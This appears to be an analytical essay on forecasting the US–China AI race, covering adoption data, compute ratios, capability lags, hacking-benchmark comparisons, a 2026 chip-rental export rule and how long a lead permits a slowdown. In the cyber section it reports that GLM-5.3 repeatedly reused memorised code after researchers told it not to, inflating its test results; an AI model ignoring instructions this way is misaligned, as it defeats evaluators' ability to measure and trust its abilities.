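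For American firms, the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey is better evidence of AI adoption than a one-off poll. It includes small and large firms, and its question covers the previous two weeks, so a trial that a firm abandoned last year does not count. The bureau widened the question from using AI to produce goods or services to using it in any business function, so figures from before and after aren't comparable. The survey can show when American adoption changed, but not which of the two countries is ahead.

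Robot counts measure machines in use. China has 5.1 times as many robots as America, but its population is four times as large, so it has about 1.3 times as many per person. Most factory robots repeat programmed movements and need no AI. The counts therefore show that China has many places where AI could be used, but they are weak evidence of how much AI is already in use there.

Counts of open models measure releases, not use, and they depend on the counting rules. China's government claimed 1,509 open models in July 2025, more than four times as many as Epoch AI's database listed for China at the end of that year. Luong explains that some trackers count every adapted version as a new model.

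Downloads are better evidence of interest in a model than of its use. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face in August 2025 and took seven of the top ten places in November and December. But one company's automated system can download the same model thousands of times, while another company can serve a million customers from a single download. Qwen also has more than 100,000 derivatives, the adapted versions that developers upload. Making a derivative takes more effort than downloading a model, but the total includes copies that developers only compressed to save memory.

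Adoption figures also mix up two of Kahl and Mitre's races. When Airbnb runs its customer service on Alibaba's Qwen, it adds to both American adoption and the spread of Chinese technology. Kahl and Mitre quote David Sacks, who said the United States would be winning if 80% of the world used American technology. Download counts can't measure that share, because people use the leading American models through their developers' own services without downloading anything.

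## Forecasting competition from each measure

A government deciding on export controls, or a company deciding whether to delay a model, needs to know where its rivals will stand in a year or two. A forecast that someone can later mark right or wrong takes five steps:

1. Name the event. It might be parity between two actors, one of them reaching a particular ability, or the size of the lead on the day AI systems take over AI research.
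2. Choose the measure closest to that event.
3. Extend the measure's trend to a date.
4. Give a range, and say what would break the trend.
5. Fix a date and a data source for checking the result.

A general index is suited to forecasting parity, and a test in one domain to forecasting a particular ability. Compute is more useful for forecasting a lead several years away, because chipmakers have already planned much of the hardware.

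State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* gets most of these steps right. It predicts that a Chinese lab will overtake the American frontier on a major leaderboard, names Arena and the Artificial Analysis index as examples, excludes wins on narrow subtasks and says the prediction will be graded in October 2026. It also requires the win to be strong enough to affect how practitioners see the field, a condition nobody can check. On the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3 ranked third in July and ninth by mid-September, so the prediction looks wrong for that leaderboard.

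### From compute to a lead in 2028

In *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes detailed scenarios of AI development, forecasts that China will trail the United States by three to six months through 2028. It estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15%, and expects those shares to hold through 2027.

The forecast gives a shorter lag than a fivefold national advantage in compute would normally suggest, because it assumes that China will pool its chips. In the scenario, China has 15% of the world's compute and in 2026 starts putting 10 of those 15 percentage points into one national project. American chips stay spread across companies, and the leading one has 15–20% of the world's total, or 1.5 to 2 times as much as the Chinese project. At 15-fold yearly growth in effective compute, that lead amounts to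 about two to three months, so the rest of the forecast lag has to come from better algorithms or some other advantage.

The assumption that China pools its compute is the easiest to check. In November 2026 Moonshot was still renting its own computing power abroad, so at least one of China's leading developers was outside any national project. If Chinese compute stays divided among developers, the 16-to-1 ratio between leading labs is the better input, and it implies a lag of about a year.

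The AI Futures Project concedes that its forecast depends on timing. It expects an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, in 2027 or 2028. China could make significant numbers of its own advanced chips by the early 2030s if America enforces its controls poorly, or by the late 2030s if it enforces them well. The group agrees that if the explosion comes in the 2030s instead, China will be in a strong position, with plenty of electricity as well as its own chips. A reader who doubts that the explosion will come before China can make its own chips therefore has little reason to rely on the forecast of three to six months.

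Anthropic's *2028* (2026) presents two scenarios. In one, the United States closes the loopholes in its chip controls, stops distillation and leads China by 12 to 24 months in 2028. In the other, it does neither, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic sells models that compete with Chinese ones and would gain from the policies it recommends, so its numbers need checking.

Anthropic cites a study estimating that, with stricter controls, America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. At 15-fold annual growth, that gives a lag of about 11 months, just below the bottom of Anthropic's range. A 24-month lag would require a ratio of 15², or 225, so chips alone don't account for the upper half of the range. Anthropic, like CNAS, argues that extra compute also compounds through research, and it expects this effect to grow as models help to build their successors.

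It is also unclear which way the ratio is moving. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027, so Nvidia's advantage doubles from 25-fold to 50-fold. Epoch AI's projections imply that the advantage instead falls from about 200-fold in 2026 to about 100-fold in 2028. Forecasters can start testing Anthropic's first scenario in 2027, because a lead of 12 months or more by 2028 would have to start appearing that year as a lag well above the seven-month average.

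### When AI speeds up AI research

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models the feedback that Anthropic describes. Capability F runs from 0, when a model can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. It grows at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) × (research compute)^0.5

where φ(F) is how productive research is with a model of capability F. The exponent of 0.5 means that quadrupling research compute doubles the pace. Gan assumes that φ rises tenfold between F = 0 and F = 1, because better models help more with research, and that a leading lab's compute doubles every six months. At full speed the whole passage takes 18 months. The first half takes about 15 of them and the second half about three.

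Because of this acceleration, the same lag in months can correspond to very different gaps in capability. Suppose a rival stays exactly six months behind. When the leader starts the passage, the rival trails by 0.06 on the index. When the leader reaches 1, the rival is at 0.29, the leader's level at month 12 according to the equation. The gap has grown about twelvefold, to 0.71. A forecast of "six months behind when AI automates AI research" could therefore describe near parity or a very large gap, depending on which point in the process the forecaster means.

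The exponent is an assumption, and others have estimated the bottleneck differently. The AI Futures Project estimates that if AI provided 1,000 times as many researchers, each as good as the best people today, while compute stayed the same, research would speed up only 25-fold. The group concludes that a Chinese advantage of two to four times in human talent would barely matter, which may be too dismissive. If speed followed a simple power law fitted to the 1,000-fold and 25-fold figures, four times the talent would make research about 1.9 times as fast, nearly what Gan's model gives for four times the compute. The group's claim that leaks of algorithmic secrets keep any advantage in ideas short-lived has better support.

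### Extrapolating the gap in general capability

If the ECI keeps rising by 14 points a year, the best model on 1 January 2027 should score about 170. The best Chinese model would score about 162 if it trails by the average lag of seven months. The lag has ranged from four to 14 months since 2023, which gives a range of 154 to 165 for the Chinese model, not counting uncertainty about the best model's score.

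Recent models fit this extrapolation. CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, had overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. Tom's Hardware reports that Epoch AI put the gap between the later GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at six to seven months.

Parity requires the follower to improve faster than the leader. If China were 8 points behind and gained 16 points a year to America's 14, it would catch up in four years. To catch up within one year, China would have to improve at a rate of 22 points a year, over 50% faster than America, and anyone forecasting this should be able to explain where the extra speed would come from.

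The lag has stayed within its range while both countries' circumstances changed a great deal, which is a reason to trust it. But it results from several factors that happen to offset each other, chiefly a large American advantage in compute and the help that Chinese developers get from American models and chips. If one of these changes quickly, the lag can leave that range without warning in the scores, because a new model's score appears months after its developer made the important decisions.

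Release schedules can also change the lag. Suppose a developer releases a model every six months, and each is four months behind at launch. Its lag grows from four months to ten between releases and averages seven. If the developer instead releases a model every 12 months, the lag peaks at 16 months and averages ten, even though each model is still four months behind at launch. The effect is smaller for a whole country because other developers release models in between.

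### When would China have a Mythos-level model?

Claude Mythos Preview was announced on 7 April 2026. If China's lag of six to seven months in general capability held, a Chinese equivalent would have appeared in October or early November. That period has passed, and whether the forecast was right depends on what "Mythos-level" means.

Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, reported that in June GLM-5.2 performed in roughly the same range as Anthropic's model at detecting flaws in targeted tests. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls. Anthropic then tested the model. According to Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test*, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. That difference could easily be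 due to chance.

Long attacks are harder to judge. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, the best result it had recorded for an open model. In separate assessments, GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios and Google's Gemini 4 Argon completed 12 of 12. The tests were not identical, and none compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos directly.

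| Meaning of "Mythos-level" | Closest Chinese result | Months after Mythos |
|---|---|---|
| Finds flaws about as well | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 2 |
| Writes working attacks about as often | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | 4 |
| Completes long attacks about as often | No direct comparison for GLM-5.3 | Unresolved |

By the first two definitions, the forecast was too late because it applied the general lag to a domain in which Chinese models were closer to the frontier. AISI had already found that GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old model on short hacking tasks and a seven-month-old one on long exercises. Adding those lags to April gives August for short tasks and November for long ones. August was right, and November is a reasonable forecast for the unresolved case. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports an American government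 estimate that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind, which would put it level with the best American models of April.

GLM-5.3's scores may overstate its ability. In one of Irregular's tests the model had to find flaws planted in open-source software, and code that it reproduced from memory contributed to about 80% of its successful runs. In a separate test it repeatedly used such code even though the researchers had told it not to. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a test that is harder to pass from memory, because the Israeli firm A Security generated new web applications with planted flaws. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run and GLM-5.3 found 86%, matching or beating five models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. This supports the view that Chinese models are good at finding flaws, but the test did not include Anthropic's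 models, so it does not show whether Chinese models match Mythos.

In late 2026 80,000 Hours still expected a Chinese model as good as Mythos "within months". This forecast is compatible with GLM-5.3's results if "as good as" covers the whole range of Mythos's abilities. It needed a named exercise and a pass mark, for example that by the end of 2026 a Chinese model would finish The Last Ones in at least three of ten runs, as the first version of Mythos Preview did. Kimi K3 finished one run in July.

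### The chip-rental rule as a test of the compute view

In November 2026 the United States cut off part of China's compute, which lets forecasters test whether compute matters as much as the AI Futures Project and Anthropic believe. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control bureau, announced a rule on "remote access" to advanced chips, meaning the use of chips in someone else's data centre. The rule, which took effect on 19 November, also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for qualifying American companies.

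National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that gives a Chinese-headquartered company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number. For an H100 that is about 989 × 16, or 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 750 H100s. Linked data centres are counted together towards the threshold.

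At 30% of peak speed, 750 H100s could perform about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, roughly half the compute used to pre-train DeepSeek V3 in 2024. A Chinese company could still rent enough compute for experiments and small models, but not for a new flagship model.

The compute view predicts that China's lag will grow, and the lag formula gives an estimate of how much. Chinese companies rent an estimated 670,000 to 9 million H100e, on top of about 2 million in China. Losing all the rented compute would cut their total by a quarter at the low end and by more than four-fifths at the high end. With 15-fold growth in effective compute, the lag would lengthen from seven months to between eight and 15.

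Most of that range falls within the four to 14 months that the lag has spanned since 2023. A ten-month lag in mid-2027 would fit the compute view, but it could also be an ordinary fluctuation. Comparing Chinese developers is a better test. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026) that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on Nvidia chips abroad, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems built from its chips. If rented compute matters, Moonshot and Alibaba should fall behind the other two.

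Chinese labs have already reported delays, but the first is weak evidence of the rule's effect. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, cites anonymous sources who said Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November. One source blamed the delay partly on American companies' defences against distillation. The rule took effect on 19 November, so it can't explain much of a delay in a model due that month. The source expected the rule to delay the model further, into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 in the meantime, built on an existing model a quarter of GLM-5.5's planned size.

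Moonshot's position is a cleaner test of the compute view. A person familiar with its operations expects that if it loses all its overseas compute, the gap between its major releases will grow from six months to 12 or more, and Kimi K4 will arrive around the middle of 2027. Moonshot has adapted by seeking compute in Europe and by distilling Google's and Meta's models instead of Anthropic's and OpenAI's. If it finds substitutes for most of what it lost, the lag will grow less than the formula suggests.

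Kyle Chan told VOA that the two American measures, defences against distillation and limits on compute, should take effect at different times. Defences against distillation mostly affect post-training, which produces the smaller updates between flagship models. Limits on compute affect the large pre-training runs behind the flagships. Slow updates in early 2027 would therefore suggest that the distillation defences are having an effect, while late or weak flagships in the second half of the year would suggest that the compute limits are.

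The rule may not last in its present form. Operators already renting chips to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue, and BIS will decide case by case. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule appears to expand BIS's authority, since the bureau had previously advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, and had asked Congress to change the law. A court challenge or generous licensing would weaken the test. A forecaster should record now what would count as a fair test, for example that BIS refuses most licence applications.

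### Companies

Forecasts about companies involve much shorter leads. On the ECI, the lead passed from one company to another 17 times between early 2024 and mid-2026, about once every seven or eight weeks. If changes came at random at that rate, the leading company would have a 57% chance of keeping the lead continuously for a month and an 18% chance of keeping it for three. Some of the changes were within the index's margin of error, so the leading companies probably changed order in real ability less often than in their scores.

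Compute also predicts a close race, at least between the two companies that compete most directly. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic on Epoch's median estimates. The lag formula converts that into a lag of less than two months, about as long as an average spell at the top of the index. With a gap that small, the order at any time depends largely on which company released a model most recently.

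Spending trends allow a forecast of when the order in compute will change. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. If the two companies' compute grows in proportion to their spending, Anthropic catches up after

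ln(1.743 ÷ 1.190) ÷ ln(4 ÷ 3) ≈ 1.3 years

or in spring 2027. The uncertainty is large because the growth rates are so close. Taking opposite ends of Epoch's ranges for the two companies' chips moves the date from before the end of 2025 to spring 2029. Epoch's estimates for December 2026 will be a good early check. On these trends they should show OpenAI's advantage down to about 10%.

Overtaking in compute would not make Anthropic the leader in capability. Another year of these growth rates would add an advantage of 1.33 times, which is worth only about five weeks. The advantage would matter more if it continued for several years. Forecasts for companies should therefore name a longer-lasting event than first place, such as one company holding the lead for six months without interruption, which has been rare enough in this period to be significant.

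### How much slowdown a lead allows

Dario Amodei argues that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, which would make a forecast of that lead a limit on policy. Taken literally, a seven-month lead allows a seven-month halt, 14 months at half speed, or 28 months at three-quarters speed, each of which uses up the whole lead. CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro would allow an eight-month halt. The lag in hacking is only four months, so a company that halted for seven months based on the general index would lose its lead in hacking after four.

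This reading assumes that the follower keeps its speed when the leader stops. It may not, because a follower that learns from the leader's models has less to learn as it gets closer. In Gan's model, the follower's progress comes partly from its own research and partly from diffusion, which closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. If the follower's own research runs at a steady speed, then

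time to catch a halted leader ÷ lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

where u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader halts. The results for two leads are:

| Share of the follower's progress from diffusion | Catch-up time, 7-month lead | Catch-up time, 4-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 months | 4 months |
| 50% | 9.7 months | 5.5 months |
| 80% | 14 months | 8 months |

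80,000 Hours makes a similar case without the mathematics. It argues that China keeps up only with American help, so the fear of being overtaken is a weaker reason not to slow down than it seems. Nobody has measured the share that comes from diffusion. Gan gets 81% by assuming, based on a figure from the AI Futures Project, that a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch a halted leader. The model is therefore not independent evidence for the 12 months.

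Compute affects how quickly a follower catches up by changing the speed of its own research. In Gan's main case, that research runs at about 13% of the leader's speed at the same level of capability. Under the square-root rule, this means the follower has about one fifty-eighth of the leader's research compute. Solving Gan's equations gives a catch-up time of a little over nine months if the leader has 16 times the follower's research compute, and 4.4 months if they have equal compute. The starting gap is six months in all three cases, so a general index would not distinguish them. Estimating how long a leader can safely halt requires the index to measure the starting gap and compute to estimate the follower's speed.

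Chip controls can therefore support a slowdown. Anthropic argues that a close race pushes companies to release models without enough safety testing and makes governments reluctant to regulate, while a long lead gives democracies "breathing room". In Gan's model, cutting the follower's compute lets the leader wait longer, even before the measured lead changes. The rental rule may already have extended the slowdown that Amodei's argument allows, though nobody can estimate by how much without knowing how much compute Chinese companies have lost.

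If both countries agree to pause AI development, their capability gap stays fixed but their stocks of chips keep growing, so a follower that secretly restarted would catch up faster the longer the pause had lasted. In Gan's example, the catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. The ECI would not change during those two years.

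Gan uses this to estimate how long such an agreement could last. To deter a secret restart, inspectors must be likely enough to discover it in time for the other country to respond, so they must look harder as the catch-up time gets shorter. In the example, monitoring must produce an average of at least 0.383 ÷ w discoveries a month if someone is cheating, where w is the catch-up time in months. Because of the cost of monitoring, neither country would accept a rate above 0.056. The two limits meet when w falls to 6.9 months, almost 19 months into the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to about 32 months, and doubling it prevents any agreement from the start. Gan chose illustrative values for how much the two countries care about survival and control, so the dates are much less reliable than the direction of the effect.
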